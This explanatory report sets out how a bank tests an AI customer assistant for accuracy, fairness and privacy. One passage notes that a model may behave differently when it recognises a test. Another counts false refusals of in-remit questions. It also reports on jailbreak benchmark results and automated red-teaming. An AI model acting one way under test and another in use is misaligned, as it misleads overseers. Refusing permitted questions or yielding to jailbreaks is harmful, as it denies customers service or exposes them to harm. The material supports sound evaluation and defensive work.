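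true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 3.4%

Of 1,000 answers, about 34 are wrong, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 966 right answers, so nearly half of its flags are false.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human check of the judge. Suppose the bank estimated the false-positive rate from 200 correct answers, of which the judge flagged six. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, and the corrected failure rate anywhere from 5.6% down to zero. The bank would do better to spend its experts' time on a larger check of the judge than on another thousand test conversations.

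At the bank's limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, this judge would flag about 31 answers in every 1,000, and 30 of those answers would be correct. The judge therefore can't measure such a low error rate directly, but it can reduce the number of answers staff read from 1,000 to 31, as long as they account for the one wrong answer in ten that it misses.

### What the public benchmarks show

HELM Safety, one of the few standard suites, averages the results of five tests. They cover social bias, requests about self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and refusal. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, although the lowest score on its chart is 0.63. The institute suggests that the benchmark may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models. Two models that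 both average 0.95 may also have quite different weaknesses. The newest models on the chart, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so a bank choosing a model now may not find its candidates there.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark of the same name as the first comprehensive industry standard for assessing the risk of AI products. The industry consortium MLCommons runs the benchmark, which tests how systems respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades them from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons has also built a second test on it that repeats the assessment with jailbreaks. In this test, MLCommons first gives each text system 1,200 ordinary prompts to establish a baseline, then measures how far the grade falls under attack.

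MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 systems. Under attack, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, five of those from "Good" to "Poor". The other four kept their grade. No system did better than "Good" against jailbreaks, and on the scale MLCommons prints with its results, even that grade appears to cover systems that respond unsafely to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts. If the bank's assistant failed that often on requests for forbidden waivers, its failure rate would be at least 30 times its limit.

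The bank can't look up its own model in these results, because MLCommons withheld the systems' names. MLCommons says the test covers only English and single messages, and that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It calls version 0.5 a draft and planned to publish version 1.0 in early 2026. The results are good evidence that ordinary safety tests overstate a system's resistance to attack, but they don't help much in judging any particular product.

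Developers could fill the gap by publishing their own results, but few do so in a comparable form. Stanford HAI looked at which benchmarks the developers of seven prominent models report. Almost all report the standard tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding. Most results are missing for nine tests of safety and responsible AI, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results for more than two of them. Stanford HAI notes that developers test for these risks internally but rarely disclose results on a shared set of benchmarks.

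Even a published score may not measure what its name suggests. Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from two benchmarks. In the first, models summarise news articles, and the rates for the 15 best models range from 1.8% to 5.4%. In the second, models answer 6,000 factual questions without being given a source, and the rates for 26 models range from 22% to 94%. The bank's assistant answers from records it is given, so the first benchmark is the closer match, though a news article is very different from a list of card payments.

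### How a good result can mislead

A benchmark loses much of its value if the model has already seen the questions. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination. To check for it, the bank can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If a model scores 95% on the public questions and 80% on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the public answers. The bank's private tests can also end up in the training data if the developer is allowed to train on what the bank sends to its servers.

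A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An account in the name of "Test Customer 4", with a balance of exactly $1,000 and no payments at weekends, doesn't look real. The bank can build more realistic accounts by copying the structure of real ones and changing the names and amounts. It should then compare the test results with a sample of live conversations of the same kind. If the assistant does much better in tests, the bank should trust the live sample.

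Test results also go out of date. A developer may update a rented model without changing its name, leaving the bank relying on tests of a model its customers no longer use. Where the contract allows, the bank should lock the model to a specific version. IMDA advises repeating the tests after a significant change to the model, the instructions or the connections to other software, and using a smaller set of tests for regular checks. Even a small edit to the instructions needs retesting, because it can correct one failure and cause another.

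The most common mistake is probably to look only at the average. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 conversations, 40 of them with second-language speakers, and finds ten failures, which gives 99% accuracy. If eight of those failures are among the 40, the assistant fails 20% of second-language speakers and 0.2% of everyone else. IMDA recommends breaking results down by topic, demographic group and type of attack. The bank needs enough cases in every group, since even no failures among 40 people is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. It should also expect false alarms. If it checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists, so it should retest any suspicious group with new cases before drawing a conclusion.

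### Practice in Singapore

In early 2025, AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran a pilot that shows how much of this testing organisations manage in practice. It paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms, and 16 of the 17 applications were already live. Two belonged to banks. UOB had an internal question-answering chatbot, and Standard Chartered had a tool that drafts emails to wealth-management clients. For the email tool, the testers measured how often drafts contained invented or contradictory statements, and how much the drafts varied when the inputs stayed the same.

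Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 found it hard to get suitable test data. Inaccuracy received attention in 15 applications, unfair bias in five, security and data disclosure in three each, and transparency towards users in one. Deployers had reason for this order because most of the applications served employees and had a person checking the output. The same order would not suit a bank whose assistant talks to customers and waives fees by itself.

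Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers is a closer model. Guardrails AI worked with the airport's staff to invent several kinds of traveller, then used an AI model to generate large numbers of unusual questions they might ask. The testers also counted false refusals, which are questions within the chatbot's remit that it declined to answer. A second firm, PRISM Eval, made thousands of automated attempts to get the chatbot to produce harmful content. The chatbot's results are not public because the organisers did not ask for access to any test results. The pilot therefore shows how firms test applications, but not how safe those applications were.

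IMDA's guidance, which draws on the pilot, is strongest on turning results into decisions. It recommends "hard gates" for severe or illegal outputs, where after a single failure the organisation must fix the system and retest it, and ordinary pass marks for the rest. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, works this way. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses to 1,600 prompts, so a chatbot could respond unsafely to 80 of them and still pass, but even one piece of harmful specialised advice would need investigation. IMDA also lets organisations relax a pass mark after testing if the failures have little impact and they document the reason. Leaving that decision to a project team with a launch date is risky, so the bank should give it to the person named for that risk in its register.

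The January guidance left agents for later. In October 2026, IMDA added a kit for testing them, following reports of agents acting in unintended ways. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit checks the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation may help the bank choose a competent tester, but the bank must still ask how many independent cases the tester ran and how often its judge was wrong.

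## Assessing and reducing unfair treatment

The bank's fairness limit allows a gap of at most 2 percentage points in the rate of wrongful refusals between customers who write standard English and those who write in a dialect or as second-language speakers. The limit covers only refusals, but the assistant can also treat people unfairly when it doesn't refuse them.

Unfair treatment takes three main forms. The first is unequal decisions, where one customer gets a waiver and another with the same claim does not. Testers can detect this by counting decisions. The second is unequal quality of service, where the assistant answers everyone but misreads some people more often. A second-language speaker, for example, may need six messages to learn what her neighbour learned in two. Testers look for this by comparing accuracy, conversation length and how many people give up. The third is demeaning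 or stereotyped content, which a person has to read and judge. If the assistant drafts a letter to a landlord that calls the tenant "hard-working despite her background", the letter insults her even if the landlord grants every request in it.

### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

Demographic parity requires the assistant to offer waivers to the same share of each group. Equal error rates mean that, in each group, the assistant wrongly refuses the same share of customers who qualify and wrongly grants waivers to the same share of those who don't.

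Suppose the bank examines 1,000 customers from each group who asked an early version of the assistant about a fee. It offered waivers to 180 of the standard-English writers and 140 of the others. The ratio of the two rates is 0.14 ÷ 0.18, or 0.78. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the bank divides it by its standard error, using the combined rate of 16%:

*z* = (0.18 − 0.14) ÷ √[0.16 × 0.84 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)] ≈ 2.4

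If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear only about 1.5% of the time. The assistant therefore probably fails demographic parity, but it may still have equal error rates:

| | Standard English | Dialect or second language |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who qualify | 200 | 150 |
| Qualifying customers offered a waiver | 164 (82%) | 123 (82%) |
| Other customers offered a waiver | 16 of 800 (2%) | 17 of 850 (2%) |
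| All waivers offered | 180 | 140 |

Here the whole gap comes from the difference in base rates, meaning the share of each group that qualifies. But if 200 customers had qualified in each group, and the rate of mistaken offers had stayed at 2%, only 124 of the 200 qualifying dialect and second-language writers would have received an offer. The assistant would have wrongly refused 38% of them, compared with 18% of qualifying standard-English writers. Both cases produce totals of 180 and 140 offers, so the totals alone are not enough to tell them apart.

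The conflict between the measures follows from a short formula. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of qualifying customers who get an offer and *f* the share of other customers who get one, then:

offer rate = *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*)

When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the offer rates differ by (*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*t* − *f*). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean that qualifying customers are no more likely to be offered a waiver than other customers. In the table, equal offer rates would require 40 more offers to the second group. Only 27 qualifying customers in that group have not received an offer, so at least 13 of the additional offers would go to people who don't qualify.

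Other pairs of measures also conflict. In the table, the error rates are equal for both groups, but 91% of the waivers offered to standard-English writers were correct, compared with 88% of those offered to other writers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved closely related results for risk scores, which were then central to a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending.

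A counterfactual test avoids the problem of base rates. The tester changes one feature, such as the customer's name or dialect, keeps the account and the request the same, and compares the decisions. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 such pairs and the decisions differ in 30. The assistant refuses only the dialect version in 24 of these pairs and only the standard version in the other six. If dialect made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The pairs are hard to write because a careless rewrite into dialect can drop a date or an amount, and the test then measures the effect of missing information.

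For the bank, equal error rates are the best basis for a limit, because a written fee policy defines who qualifies. However, neither error rates nor counterfactual tests can show that the policy itself is unfair. If the policy requires five years as a customer, it excludes most people who immigrated recently, and an assistant that applies it perfectly will pass both tests. Demographic parity would reveal the gap, so the bank should calculate that too and look for the cause when the gap is large.

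### The four-fifths rule and the law

Under the four-fifths rule from US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The assistant's ratio of 0.78 would fail, though four more waivers in the second group would have brought it to 0.80.

The rule does not account for sample size. Offers to 18 of 100 and 14 of 100 give the same 0.78, but *z* is only about 0.8, so chance could easily explain the gap. The result also depends on whether the bank compares offers or refusals. The refusal rates are 82% and 86%, and their ratio of 0.95 looks harmless. When nearly everyone is approved, the rule does not detect large relative differences in error rates. If the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of qualifying customers in one group and 4% in the other, the second group's error rate is twice the first's, but the ratio of approval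 rates is 0.98.

The rule never applied to fee waivers, and it lost its official standing in hiring in December 2026. It was part of guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to implement Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that Title VII also covers disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this into the statute in 1991. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

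In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines were unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The office would presume that selection procedures are job-related and impose liability only where the evidence suggests intentional discrimination. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

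The commission also ended the annual reports in which larger employers gave the race and sex of their workers. In WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press story, the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that collecting these numbers pushes employers to manage them. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replies that discrimination will be harder to prove without the data. Both could be right, since publishing a ratio can expose a biased practice but can also tempt a company to change the ratio without changing the practice.

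Title VII has not changed. Private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, as the law firm Ogletree points out, and employers have lost the protection the guidelines gave to properly validated tests. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC before the policy changed, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the old legal question of whether a screening device measures what the job requires applies equally to AI that scores CVs.

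The bank has to look mainly at lending law, which covers a waiver on a credit card but probably not one on a checking account. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its rules under that Act, effective 21 July 2026. Four organisations sued in May, arguing in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. The bank has less freedom in Ireland, because the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services and forbids neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless the business can justify them. Dialect is not a protected characteristic in itself, but it often goes with ethnicity or national origin.

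The bank should therefore keep measuring adverse impact. The National Law Review explains that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination. The bank should be more careful about how it responds to a gap. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, giving one group extra waivers to improve a ratio would itself be discrimination. Improving the assistant's understanding of dialect is much easier to defend, and it is also a better fix because the waivers then go to customers who qualify.

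### What the experiments found

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is the best-known test for stereotypes. Parrish and colleagues (2022) wrote about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine social categories, including age, race and disability. A typical item describes two people and asks which of them behaved badly. In one version, the text does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". In the other, the text gives the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype. Using both versions detects models that rely on stereotypes as well as models that always choose "unknown".

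A model that scores well on such a test may still give biased answers when the questions are altered. In *FLEX*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) took questions from BBQ and two similar benchmarks that GPT-3.5 had answered neutrally, and altered them in whatever way most reliably led it to a biased answer. They then tested seven other models on the resulting 3,145 items. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 78%, and that of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, fell from 67% to 37%. Because of how the items were selected, these drops are larger than a random set of questions would produce. The models are also old. Conflicting instructions did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy, but small changes such as typing errors and paraphrases lowered it from 79% to 65%. This matters for the bank because ordinary customers also make typing errors.

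Multiple-choice questions also differ greatly from real conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., OpenAI, 2024) studied ChatGPT's answers to real requests while changing only the user's name. A second model was used to identify differences between the answers and judge whether they reflected harmful stereotypes. Overall quality did not differ by the gender or ethnicity that the name suggested. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in about 1 in 1,000 answers on average, and in up to 1 in 100 for the worst combination of an older model and a task. They were most common in answers to requests for stories. The second model's judgments matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race, so the findings on race are weaker.

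A dialect can have a much larger effect than a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which several language models judged speakers from statements in African American English or standard American English. In hypothetical criminal cases with no other evidence, the models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the speakers of standard American English. A bank assistant has far more relevant information, which should reduce the effect, but the result is still a good reason to vary dialect as well as names in counterfactual tests.

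Deployers cannot rely on an instruction not to discriminate to remove bias from hiring decisions. Earlier studies had suggested that such instructions could work, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that they failed when the test included realistic details: a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a demand such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. This happened in commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, as well as in open-weight ones. The bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, so a tester who looks only for bias against Black candidates and women could miss it. The models also inferred demographic information from details such as the name of a college, so deleting candidates'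 names would not be enough.

The bank should therefore test its anti-bias instruction together with the full fee policy and brand guidance that the assistant will use.

Differences between languages mostly affect quality of service. Stanford HAI reports that on HELM Arabic, a set of tests in Arabic, a model developed in the region scored higher than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company with many Arabic-speaking customers should include regional models in its comparison. It should also test dialects separately, given the steep losses in the Slovenian test described earlier. Stanford HAI adds that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time does not exist, so nobody can say with much confidence whether models are becoming fairer overall.

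### Certifying a model and testing a use

These experiments measured different things in different settings, and a model that does well in one may do badly in another. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem has no general solution. They found that each of the main technical definitions of fairness either makes no logical sense for a general-purpose model or is infeasible in practice. Demographic parity, for example, needs a defined decision and a defined population, and a model that writes poems, code and job references has neither. Withholding sensitive attributes such as race and sex is impractical because they appear throughout ordinary text. There are also too many combinations of use, language and group to test. Twenty uses, ten languages and twelve groups make 2,400 combinations. Testing them all would take more than 2.7 million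 cases at the 1,140 per group that the bank needs for one comparison, and would not cover uses beyond those twenty.

However, nobody deploys a model for every use at once. The bank's waiver decision has two outcomes, a written policy and a known population, so all the measures above apply to it. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluation in specific contexts, so they disagree with this less than their paper's title suggests. Their argument refutes a supplier's claim that its model is "certified fair", but not a deployer's claim that one decision stayed within a stated limit for stated groups.

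The narrower the use, the better this reply holds. The bank can test waivers thoroughly. It can test account questions fairly well if it covers the common topics in the way each group writes. Letters are harder to test because customers can ask for a letter about almost anything, and finding no unfair treatment in a sample of letters to merchants is weak evidence that a letter to an immigration lawyer will be fair.

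### Controls, from the training data to the appeal

Developers can start with the training data. More text in a neglected dialect should improve a model's accuracy in that dialect, but equal amounts of text do not guarantee equal accuracy, and text by or about a group may contain stereotypes. A deployer that rents its model can still change the text it gives the model. The bank could rewrite its fee policy in plainer language and include messages from second-language speakers among any examples in its instructions.

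Preference training, in which a model learns from graders' choices between answers, works well against open insults because graders notice them, but less well against bias that no single answer reveals. Hofmann and colleagues found that such training improved what models said about Black people when asked directly, but prejudice against African American English remained. A grader who sees one polite refusal cannot tell that the model would have granted the same request in standard English. To detect this bias, graders would have to compare answers to matched requests that differ only in dialect.

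Instructions are the cheapest control, and a bank should include one. It should rely on the instruction only to the extent that a test of the complete system shows that it works.

Karvonen and Marks had much better results from editing the model's internal representations. While a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can run it on texts that differ only in, say, the candidate's gender, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The difference gives a direction **d** (scaled to length 1) that corresponds to gender. In use, software then replaces each activation **h** with

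**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **d**)**d** + *m***d**

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit leaves the rest of the activation alone but gives every candidate the same value along the gender direction. It reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance, even though the directions came from a simple artificial dataset.

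The method needs access to the model's activations, so the bank cannot use it on a rented model unless the developer provides that access. It also works only for attributes someone has thought to look for. Dialect would be hard to handle because the model needs some of the same information to understand the message.

For a decision with clear rules, the best control is to have ordinary software make it instead of the model. The fee policy depends on facts that such software can check, such as the type of fee and the date of the last waiver. The model would then only recognise the request, pass it on and explain the result, and the software would not use the customer's name or dialect to decide. The bank would still have to test whether the model recognises requests equally well however customers word them. "Can yous do anything about this charge?" is a request for a waiver, and if the assistant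 treats it as a question about the charge, the software never checks whether the customer qualifies. This approach does not suit decisions that need judgement, such as whether a bereaved customer deserves an exception, and the bank should pass those to staff.

Customers also need a way to appeal to a person, but appeals can widen a gap between groups. Suppose that each month the assistant wrongly refuses 120 (4%) of the 3,000 qualifying customers who write in a dialect or as second-language speakers, and 180 (2%) of the 9,000 others. If 10% of the wrongly refused customers in the first group appeal and 30% in the second, and every appeal succeeds, 108 and 126 people remain without their waivers. The rates are then 3.6% and 1.4%, and the gap has grown from 2 points to 2.2, above the bank's limit. The bank could avoid this by having staff review every refusal, not only those that customers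 appeal. At 30 seconds each, reviewing about 8,300 refusals would take roughly 70 hours a month.

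## Assessing and protecting privacy

The bank's assistant can put personal information at risk in four ways. The model may reproduce text from its training data. The software around the model may retrieve one customer's record for another, or bring up a remembered detail in the wrong context. The model may infer something sensitive from records that never mention it. The bank or the developer may keep customers' messages too long, or reuse them for another purpose. Each risk needs its own test, and a control that prevents one often doesn't prevent the others.

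### Memorised training data

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages of its training text word for word, including people's contact details. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), later studies found more memorisation in larger models, with longer prompts and for passages repeated in the training data. Rare or unique strings, such as account numbers, are also at risk.

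The standard test for memorisation gives a model the start of a training passage and measures how likely the model is to continue with the exact words that follow. Researchers measure the continuation's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce a given 50-token continuation only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so even a small probability of an exact match is strong evidence of memorisation.

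Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, ran this test on 200 books and 14 models, and counted a 50-token passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. Most of the models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole collection, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book, and the researchers recovered an almost perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book. As a check, they tried books published after the model's training, and only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

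A developer could therefore truthfully report a memorisation rate below 1% even if anyone could extract from the model all its training data about one particular person. Famous books are an extreme case of memorisation, probably because so many websites quote them. Someone whose court record appears on hundreds of sites might be exposed in the same way, though few bank customers are.

Short matches are easy to misread, because a good model can guess the end of a common phrase. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found that the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of 10-token continuations from Wikipedia text in its training data. It also reproduced about 1.8% from comparable text that it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just predictability. They recommend scoring each suspected passage against *N*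 similar passages from outside the training data:

*p* = (1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) ÷ (*N* + 1)

The bank can use the same formula with planted marker strings, which researchers call canaries. Suppose it pays the developer to train the model further on old chat transcripts. Before the training, the bank invents 1,000 random reference numbers, plants one in the transcripts and holds back the other 999. If the trained model gives the planted number a higher probability than all the others, *p* is 1 in 1,000, and the bank can be fairly sure that the model memorised it. The bank can also plant some numbers once and others ten times to learn how much repetition affects memorisation. If a planted number doesn't stand out, the result is less conclusive, because a different prompt might still bring it out.

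These tests measure what a determined person could obtain. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured what three open models reproduce without such effort. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were long word-for-word copies of training text, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the prompts came from training documents. But with no prompt, or a single common word, the models often reproduced as much as they did with prompts from training documents. Most of that text was software licences, code and templates that appeared many times in the training data.

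Membership tests check whether a particular record was in the training data, without trying to recover it. This matters when inclusion alone is revealing, for example if a bank trained a model only on customers in debt counselling. The strongest tests use many reference models, some trained with the record and some without, to learn how its presence changes a model's behaviour. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models. They scored the test by how often it rated a random training record as more likely to have been in the training data than a random outside record, where guessing would score 50%. Under typical training conditions, the score stayed below 70%. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from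 62% to 74%.

This is mildly reassuring, though the largest model had only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than commercial models have. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership tests and success at extracting text. A developer that reports that membership tests do poorly on its model has therefore not shown that the model keeps training text private.

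### Records, memories, inferences and logs

Canaries can also show when the system retrieves the wrong customer's records. The bank can create pairs of invented customers with similar names, put a unique value in each account, log in as one customer and ask for the other's details in many ways. Testers should search both the model's input and its reply for the other customer's value. If the value appears in the input but not the reply, retrieval has still failed, and the model just happened not to reveal the value.

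Assistants with persistent memory, which carry details from one conversation to the next, need a similar check. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika distinctive details about two invented people. The memory that users could inspect contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. All five still revealed some details after the researchers had deleted everything. When Gemini sent emails in a separate trial, 31.9% of the tested details reached the recipients. A test with two invented people is too small to rank the products, but it shows that users can't assume deleted information is gone.

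An assistant can also disclose a detail it holds legitimately to someone who shouldn't have it. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting. A patient's weight belongs in a conversation with her doctor, but not in her loan application. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested models for such violations using ten invented people. For each person, a model had about 147 remembered details and 46 messages to write to recipients such as landlords and employers. They checked whether the model ever disclosed each detail in a message where it didn't belong.

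Over five attempts at each message, the share of details that models wrongly disclosed ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. One message revealed to a loan officer how much weight the applicant had lost, and another revealed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord. GPT-4o's share was low partly because it disclosed less overall, and it included only 44% of the details that the messages needed. Testing GPT-5 on a single task would have greatly understated the problem, because it wrongly disclosed 0.1% of details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it attempted each of them five times.

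Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced the leaks, but the model also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before answering worked better in a test on Qwen-3 30B, with almost no loss of useful content. These models are now old, and GPT-5 produced the labels for what was appropriate, which could have favoured it. The researchers also used only clear cases and counted only explicit disclosures, so they may have missed subtler leaks.

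The bank's assistant drafts letters, so the bank should run a small version of this test. It could list the details needed in a letter disputing a card payment, fill the account with other details, and count how many of the unneeded details the assistant includes and how many of the needed ones it omits.

Inference is harder to test, because there is no stored value to search for. The bank can use pairs of invented accounts that differ only in a few purchases, such as vitamins and loose clothing, and check whether the assistant treats one customer as pregnant in its replies, letters or notes. The assistant may also infer private facts by combining details from separate conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. The bank's best protection is to give the model less data. For example, the model needs the balance and the dates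 to answer a question about an overdraft fee, but not the names of the shops.

Customers and employees can leak confidential data in the messages they send to a chatbot. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu et al., 2025) describes how Samsung employees pasted confidential source code and meeting recordings into ChatGPT while asking for help with routine work. To test its own storage, the bank can send a message containing a canary (a unique string) and search its logs, backups and analytics tools for it the day after the message's retention period ends. For the developer's servers, it probably has to rely on the contract and an auditor.

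Deleting logs sooner limits the damage if they leak. At a million conversations a month, a bank that keeps everything for seven years holds 84 million conversations, while one that deletes them after 30 days holds about a million. The bank could keep records of its 20,000 monthly waiver requests for longer, because customers may contest those decisions.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change the finished model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

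Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The δ (delta) term allows a tiny probability that the limit fails, and the following calculation omits it.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer trained on a certain record, which means odds of 1 to 1. Studying the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*^ε. At ε = 2 that is about 7.4, so the attacker's confidence can rise to at most 7.4 ÷ 8.4, or about 88%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach only about 7%. These limits hold even against someone with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers usually learn much less.

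Developers achieve this by changing how the model learns:

1. The software draws a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, it computes a gradient **g**, the list of adjustments to the model's numbers that would improve its prediction of that example.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*, replacing **g** with **g** × min(1, *C* ÷ ‖**g**‖).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, divides by the batch size and adjusts the model.

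Clipping limits how much an unusual example, such as a page with someone's account number, can affect each training step. The noise then hides whether the example was included. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget, so developers have to choose the amount of noise and the number of steps together. Large batches help because the same noise matters less when more examples contribute to the sum.

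*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this method for the whole training of a model with a billion parameters. The privacy budget was ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each batch had about 518,000 sequences. Google then tested the model on roughly a million training passages and detected no memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had some. By the rule of three, the true rate on that test is probably below 3 in a million.

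Differential privacy considerably reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). All scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
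|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual accuracy of text on AI topics (FactScore) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google says its VaultGemma model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Differential privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

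The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, rather than a person's privacy as a whole. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. For a text that appears three times, the budgets add up to ε = 6, and the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to 99.8%. With seven copies, the guarantee puts practically no limit on that confidence. The same applies to a person described in many different documents.

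A model trained with differential privacy, such as VaultGemma, would not help the two J. Martins either. Differential privacy protects the data used in training, but the wrong balance reaches the model later, through retrieval, so VaultGemma could output it as readily as any other model.

### Why a permission check is stronger than an instruction

Suppose the bank's retrieval system picks the wrong customer's record in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, or 100 times a month. The bank instructs the model never to reveal another person's details, and the model follows the instruction 99% of the time. That leaves one leak a month, which is the bank's limit. If an update by the developer lowers the rate to 97%, there are three leaks a month. Failures this rare are unlikely to show up in the bank's tests.

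A permission check limits retrieval to the logged-in customer's own records, whether or not the model follows its instructions. The bank's software attaches her account number to every database request, so no wording, misunderstanding or model update can reveal the other Martin's balance. The check also limits what a fraudster can steal by prompt injection. It can still contain a programming error, but engineers can read the code and test each path to the database, and the code behaves the same way every time.

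The check must take the account number from the login, not from the conversation, or a customer could obtain another customer's records by typing that customer's number. Search indexes, temporary copies and stored memories need the same check as the main database. The check can't correct the error if an employee files a document under the wrong customer.

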